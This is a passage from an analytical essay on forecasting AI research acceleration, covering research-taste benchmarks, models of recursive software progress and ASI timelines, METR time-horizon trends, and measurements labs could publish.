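The experts invented nothing either. Of their final submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining known techniques is a sensible strategy for anyone with 40 hours on one chip and a score to raise, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. But the rapid growth in the multiplier comes from better use of known ideas, and there is no direct evidence that the same growth applies to finding new ones. If one submission in 200 were inventive, a sample of 540 would still contain none about 7% of the time,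 so the true rate could still be high enough to matter to a large laboratory.

Jaffe and Sherburn give reasons why their figures may be too high or too low as a guide to AI research in general. The tasks are small and quick to score, and they require no coordination with others, which probably makes the models look better than they would in general research. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, and progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. The figures may be too low because Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best performance out of each model, and AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill. Large laboratories also run many experiments in parallel, where taste may be improving faster or slower than when experiments run one at a time, though Jaffe and Sherburn think faster is more likely.

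### Predicting a result before running the experiment

A researcher who could predict every result would hardly need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The model read each experiment's description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the new validation score. They divided the error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that attempt, so that a model gets no credit for small errors just because the scores barely change.

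Predicting that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeated runs of the same experiment differ. The best models' error is about halfway between these values. It has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, a trend that would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Since the multiplier has grown much faster, models must have become better researchers in other ways too, such as by proposing better experiments.

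Predicting which of two ideas will do better is easier than predicting a score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) uses pairs of competing methods from conference papers, along with their results on several benchmarks. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

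Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two ideas presented in both orders, so a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. The untrained model may therefore have had some ability to compare the ideas, but training clearly helped a great deal.

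Published papers usually report that their own new method wins, so a system could score well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether or not the newer idea was the better one, but they couldn't rule out other shortcuts. A stronger test used 33 comparisons based on unpublished ideas, half of them proposed by AI. People had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Accuracy fell to 63.6%, or 21 out of 33. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

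The comparison with people was also small, covering 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The system was right on 29 pairs, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22, or 48.9%. The experts took about nine minutes per pair, much less than they might spend before committing to a project. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, little more than the 69% expected from five people flipping coins, so they had almost no shared sense of which idea would win.

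Even modest accuracy is useful when testing is expensive. If an idea's predicted and actual quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then:

share of pairs ranked correctly = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

An accuracy of 63.6% corresponds to an r of about 0.41. If researchers pick the most promising-looking of ten ideas before running any experiments, the earlier formula for the best of several draws implies that their pick would be 0.41 × 1.54 = 0.63 standard deviations better than average. With 77% accuracy, r is 0.75 and the advantage is 1.16 standard deviations.

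Whether this works in practice is still unclear. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models that need relatively little compute can match or beat leading models at such comparisons, but acknowledges that it lacks the experiments to show how much these models would help someone choose among new ideas.

### Judging whether a project is worth doing

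An experiment that shows which method scores higher doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Much of this research concerns the risks of future systems, so no experiment can settle which proposal is best. The paper therefore used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard.

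Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each proposal. At first, their preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal. More often, they had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

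Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the range expected from chance extends about ten points on either side of 50%. Fable 5 was only narrowly above that range, and the other leading models, including newer ones such as Opus 5, were within it.

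Part of the problem is that models often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question that prompted it, though they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points. The conditions also differed, because the researchers discussed and revised their judgements, while each model judged alone.

A model can therefore beat experts on TasteVal and still do badly on TASTE. Opus 5 did about as well as the experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 1.29, but no better than chance on TASTE. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score, lets it learn from successive experiments, and measures what it achieves. TASTE gives it two finished plans and tests whether it can pick the one experienced people would prefer. A low score on TASTE could mean that the model has poor judgement, or that its judgement differs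 from that of ten particular researchers.

Every benchmark that relies on opinion shares this weakness. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares models' judgments of 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Reviewers and researchers can agree with one another and still be wrong about which work will succeed. Models are improving quickly at designing experiments for a given problem, but there is little evidence that they are getting better at choosing the problem, and forecasters have no good way to measure it.

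### Whether taste comes from experiments

Taste and the number of experiments, treated so far as separate inputs to research, may depend on each other. Researchers learn which experiments on a language model will be informative largely by running experiments and seeing what happens, and what they learn in one field is only partly useful in another. A laboratory that runs more experiments should therefore develop better taste, and its later experiments should be better than its earlier ones. Reasoning can improve the choice of experiments, but it can't fully replace this experience.

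Taste can also become outdated as a field advances, and this happens quickly in AI. A researcher who learned from the 2021 tests of the transformer that changes like GeGLU help would have wasted an experiment on GeGLU five years later, when it no longer improved on the standard design.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, supports the idea that experiments build taste. It draws on more than 2,600 records of past experiments in nine research settings, which took over 171,000 hours of computing on AI chips. When models had access to knowledge from earlier experiments in a setting, the correlation between their ranking of changes not yet tried there and the true ranking rose by 0.27. When they used the rankings to choose a limited number of experiments over several rounds, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger.

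Knowledge from other settings still made it 11.6% larger. Much of what the models learned therefore carried over, at least between related kinds of AI research, so taste may be less tied to one field than the argument assumes. Adding this knowledge could also improve the rankings more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort.

Other evidence suggests that a researcher doesn't need first-hand experience. GPT-4.1 learned to compare ideas from 6,000 published results without running any of the experiments. Opus 5.5 began each TasteVal attempt with what it had learned in training, and after about two dozen experiments it was ahead of specialists who had worked in the field for years. This shows that taste can be passed on through written records and copied to every instance of a model at once. It doesn't show that taste can develop without experiments, because in both cases somebody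 else had done them.

Experience doesn't guarantee good research taste. Most of the experts in Wen and colleagues' comparison had published on the topic they judged, yet together they did no better than chance. Researchers may learn little from experience when each project takes months, because they see few results and can easily misread those. If so, faster experiments could improve their judgement by giving them more feedback.

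The evidence on how fast taste loses its value is weak. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, on the same pairs as GPT-4.1, and GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7%. They suspect outdated knowledge was part of the reason, but GPT-3.5 is also a much weaker model, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

A simple model shows how learning and ageing combine. Let T be a laboratory's stock of taste, E the number of experiments it runs per year, and F the speed at which the field advances. The laboratory gains an amount a from each experiment, and each unit of progress in the field makes a fraction b of its taste obsolete:

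change in T per year = aE − bFT

Taste stops changing when the gains equal the losses, at T = aE / (bF). If one laboratory doubles its experiments while the rest of the field carries on as before, its taste eventually doubles too, so it gains more than it would from the extra experiments alone. If every laboratory doubles its experiments and the field advances twice as fast, taste returns to its old level, and each laboratory runs twice as many experiments without choosing them any better.

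The gain from each experiment also depends on whether anyone learns from it. OpenAI's agents already do several days of work per researcher per day, more than a person could study closely. If nobody reads the results, a is close to zero for the additional experiments, and human taste improves no faster than before and becomes outdated sooner. Laboratories could avoid this by keeping good records of their experiments, including failures, and giving those records to the models that choose the next experiments.

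## Using iteration speed to forecast breakthroughs

The commenter's forecast multiplies a past rate of breakthroughs by the growth in experiments. A forecaster can allow for some of the other premises by adding a term for each:

breakthroughs per year = past rate × (growth in experiments)^a × recognition / difficulty

The exponent a measures how much extra experiments are worth when many run at the same time. Ten times as many experiments are worth ten times as much if a is 1, and √10, or about 3.2, times as much if a is 0.5. Recognition is the share of real successes that researchers notice, and difficulty is the number of experiments a breakthrough takes, both relative to their earlier values.

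Suppose the past rate is 0.1 breakthroughs a year and AI tools let researchers run ten times as many experiments. Under strict proportionality the rate rises to one a year, and the chance of at least one breakthrough within five years is 1 − e^(−5), or 99%. Now suppose that a is 0.5, that researchers recognise 80% as many of their real successes as before, and that breakthroughs have become twice as hard to find:

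0.1 × 10^0.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.126

At about 0.13 breakthroughs a year, the chance within five years is 47%. With no speed-up at all it would be 39%.

These three values are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for AI research. The table shows the effect of changing one while the other two stay the same.

| Calculation | Breakthroughs per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
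| No speed-up | 0.10 | 39% |
| Ten times the experiments, all three corrections | 0.13 | 47% |
| Recognition unchanged | 0.16 | 55% |
| Difficulty unchanged | 0.25 | 72% |
| Exponent of 1 | 0.40 | 86% |
| No corrections | 1.00 | 99% |

The exponent affects the forecast most. If it is below 0.4, running ten times as many experiments doesn't make up for the other two corrections, and the rate falls below its starting value. Ning and colleagues' ten specialised agents achieved slightly more per trial than a single agent, which suggests an exponent near 1 for small teams. The limits on parallel work that Trammell describes suggest a lower exponent for very large teams.

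The starting rate matters even more. One breakthrough in a decade is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.56 a year. After all three corrections, that range puts the chance of a breakthrough between 2% and 97%.

How much the speed-up helps also depends on why breakthroughs become harder. If faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the speed-up raises the chance from 39% to 47%. If breakthroughs would have become twice as hard anyway, the forecast without a speed-up is 0.05 a year, or a 22% chance, and the extra experiments more than double that chance.

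### The AI Futures Model

The calculation above leaves out research taste and treats the speed-up as a single event. But better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, simulates this loop. It represents progress as smooth growth in effective compute, with no breakthroughs. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that present-day methods would need to match a given model.

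1. **Coding labour.** People and AI systems share the coding. As effective compute grows, AI can take over more of the tasks, but the tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the ones that still need people hold up the rest. The model then takes the square root of total labour to allow for the limits of parallel work, so four times as many coders count as twice as many.
2. **Experiment throughput.** Coding labour and compute for experiments combine through the same kind of formula that Davidson used, with a ρ of about −0.155. Compute also has diminishing returns, since the model raises it to the power 0.65. The result measures useful experimental work, not the number of experiments.
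3. **Research effort.** This is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste.
4. **Software efficiency.** Research effort makes training more efficient, but each gain makes the next one harder. As in the Jones equation, the growth rate of software efficiency S is research effort / S^β. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.
5. **Effective compute.** This is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It feeds back into the first and third steps, because more capable AI can do more of the coding and has better taste.

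The diminishing returns are strong. If coding labour and compute have equal weight in the second step, ten times the labour alone multiplies throughput by 1.7, ten times the compute alone by 2.0, and ten times both by 3.7. The last figure is equivalent to an exponent of 0.57 in the simple calculation, close to the illustrative 0.5. This isn't independent support for 0.5, because the model's parameters also rest largely on judgement.

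The median human researcher has a taste score of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a score of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies the score by about 1.5. The taste of AI systems rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining people and AI systems.

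The throughput values come from estimates of how much faster research would go if a company had, for example, ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. The 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201. A survey on how taste varies among researchers had only 12 respondents.

One researcher who went through the model with Kokotajlo and colleagues objected that averaging everyone's taste probably undervalues the best few people, who set the direction for the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues had meant to change this but ran out of time. The researcher also objected that, under the model, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times the taste, and nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the model limits taste, and that in their survey its growth per standard deviation looked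 about constant among people. The survey supports the curve within the human range, but the largest effects occur beyond it.

Other objections point towards faster progress. The throughput formula may fail when labour is extremely plentiful, because a superhuman researcher might need less compute per experiment. Large numbers of AI researchers might also coordinate better than people, which would make the square root too severe a penalty.

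The model's makers don't rely on its output alone either. With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation takes about five years to go from an AI that can do all the coding to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. After considering what the model leaves out, Lifland estimated two years.

### What TasteVal's trend does to the model

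The time from automated coding to ASI depends heavily on how fast AI systems' research taste improves. If it improves fast enough, each doubling of software efficiency can take less time than the one before, even without more coding labour or chips, until progress nears physical limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a taste-only singularity.

Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. When software efficiency doubles and the chips stay the same, research effort rises by a factor of 2^m, while further progress becomes 2^β times harder. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^(m − β), and a taste-only singularity requires m to be greater than β. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

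- If m is 1.5, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months. Without physical limits, infinitely many would fit into 41 months.
- If m is 0.5, the next two take 17 and 24 months, and progress slows down.

The value for taste came from expert judgement until Jaffe and Sherburn replaced it with the trend from TasteVal. They plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every eight points.

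| Over 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of ASI | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |
| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the trend since GPT-5.2 continues, and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing a worthwhile problem, improve as fast as the skills it does measure. They also assume that taste grows as fast in frontier research as on small tasks with quick, reliable scores. If the unmeasured skills improve more slowly, the results are upper bounds.

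The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original value of about eight. The final scores on TasteVal show no such acceleration, so the change in the forecast depends on measuring taste by the compute it saves.

In a second model, from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues calculated that software progress would sustain itself if each point on the index raised the log of research effort by more than 0.154. They estimated the increase at about 0.09, not counting taste. On TasteVal's trend, the log of effective compute for experiments rises by ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point, but this counts only in proportion to the share of spending that goes to AI-directed experiments.

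With that addition, Jaffe and Sherburn found that if AI does all the research, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the spending still goes to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. So even very fast improvement in taste may have a limited effect while people still do much of the work.

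### Whether progress needs a breakthrough

The commenter forecast breakthroughs because they thought AGI would require at least one more. Many forecasters instead extend existing trends and expect ordinary progress to be enough. If those forecasters are right, the rate of breakthroughs is the wrong quantity to forecast.

Their best-known evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues:

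- A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or about nine months.
- A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace an error that large would shift the dates above by only about four months.

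However, doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the time horizon can occur because AI has reached a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder, rather than because of a new idea.

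A larger problem is that the trend covers work that a computer can check. METR also gave models tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If reinforcement learning can't teach this kind of judgement, models could reach a time horizon of a year without being able to choose good research directions. Some forecasts would then depend on a breakthrough again.

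A forecast that extends a trend still depends on assumptions about breakthroughs. The recent growth in time horizons comes partly from reasoning models, one of the two largest advances since 2012 in the earlier list. Someone who extends that growth by two years assumes that reasoning models will produce much more improvement, that another advance of similar size will arrive, or that many smaller ones will add up to the same effect.

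### One large advance or many small ones

The timing of the first acceleration suggests that a large advance caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, which seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. It adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 make the effect easier to see. In a reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss after pre-training does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. A gain in capability without a lower loss must therefore come from somewhere else. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, a capability index used by Anthropic:

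| Model | Loss after pre-training | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o1 gained 15.5 points with practically the same loss, and o3 added another 6.5. o1 looks like one large advance, and o3 like a further gain from developing it. But gains after pre-training can also come in smaller steps. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

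Even a large advance can be hard to see in a trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt looked for jumps in AI progress. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and a historical average of about 210. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, yet he found no very large jumps. He would expect this if researchers take years to learn how best to use a breakthrough.

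Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes the faster growth to a temporary cause, the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is also the rate Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026. The slowdown had not arrived by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

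The acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 looks more gradual. It looks steady when the company's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the public models alone could suggest one sudden step at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after. We should expect steady acceleration if AI assistance produces many modest improvements. That explanation would also fit the results of TasteVal, where models got better at combining known techniques but invented no new ones.

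Small improvements can add up. In small-scale tests by Patel and Han, six years of improvements in text made training 12.0 times more efficient, or about 1.5-fold a year. Six years of improvements in model design and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient, or about 1.2-fold a year.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed at about the same time that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Larger training runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's recent gains. The disclosure doesn't show how many ideas were responsible, because a few large gains and hundreds of small ones can produce the same total. Anthropic might be able to use its records to determine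 which happened, although METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

The evidence suggests that a large advance probably started the faster growth of 2024, while many smaller gains may account for more of the acceleration since. A forecaster who counts only breakthroughs would miss those smaller gains.

### Asking forecasters about the pace

A forecaster can also estimate the speed of AI progress directly, without considering breakthroughs or experiments. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events), whether progress would triple in speed before 2029.

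The survey defined progress as growth in effective compute, which increases with both bigger training runs and better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge which models were equally capable.

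The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute unlikely and considered improvements after pre-training the most likely to speed up. The survey then asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain abilities by 2027:

- If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.
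- If AI did better than people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, the estimates hardly changed, because many participants already expected this.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate after hearing about month-long projects, which suggests they saw success on long tasks as evidence of real automation. The experts' median barely changed. The sample is very small, some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

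The survey also predates the strongest evidence of an acceleration. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though a doubling at one company is still less than a tripling across the field. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. People who study the subject closely had therefore recently guessed too low, which is a reason to give the experts' 20% more weight than the superforecasters' 8%.

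### Measurements that would improve the forecast

Companies hold most of the data needed for a better forecast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data are mainly benchmark results, which may not show how much AI speeds up research. The paper proposes measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track, several of which correspond to terms in the calculation at the start of this section.

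Four of them would measure what goes into research. The number of researchers and how they divide their time would show whether agents are replacing human work or adding to it. The distribution of compute would show how much goes to experiments, large training runs and running the agents themselves. The fourth is the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to things like chips instead of salaries, which should rise as AI takes over the work. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, and suggest that governments could collect commercially sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals.

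Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) provides a first set of such figures, including the share of the company's research that AI performs and how the company allocates compute. Regular figures from several companies would be more useful than one snapshot, because a forecast depends on how these quantities change.

Chan and colleagues also recommend randomised comparisons, which can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes at a company. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This speed-up is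 relative to Opus 4.6 rather than to working without AI, and it was measured on a task with a clear score. Repeating the test with more agents per person would help estimate the exponent a.

To estimate recognition, companies could look back at work that passed review and count the errors that reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues propose such retrospectives to check whether people still oversee AI research effectively, and think this would take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Companies could also retest a random sample of rejected ideas, some at a larger scale, to estimate how many good ones they reject.

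Difficulty is harder to estimate, because growing compute makes past ideas look better than they were. Davidson (2026) suggests a correction in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain may appear only at the larger scale, so the company also trains a model with the new methods and 10^25 operations. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this model, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient without the extra compute.

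The difference matters for the AI Futures Model because overstating past gains from better methods makes β look too small and a taste-only singularity look too likely. Davidson guesses that the error is small, because companies already compare their methods every few months and compute grows little between comparisons, but only the companies can check this.

Answering the commenter's original question would still require a separate measurement. A company could log every new idea it tests, along with the compute each test uses, the size of any gain and whether that gain holds at larger scale. A few years of records would show whether large gains become more frequent when the company runs experiments more often. They would also show how heavy-tailed the gains are, which determines whether doubling the number of experiments mostly produces more small improvements or occasionally a very large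 one.
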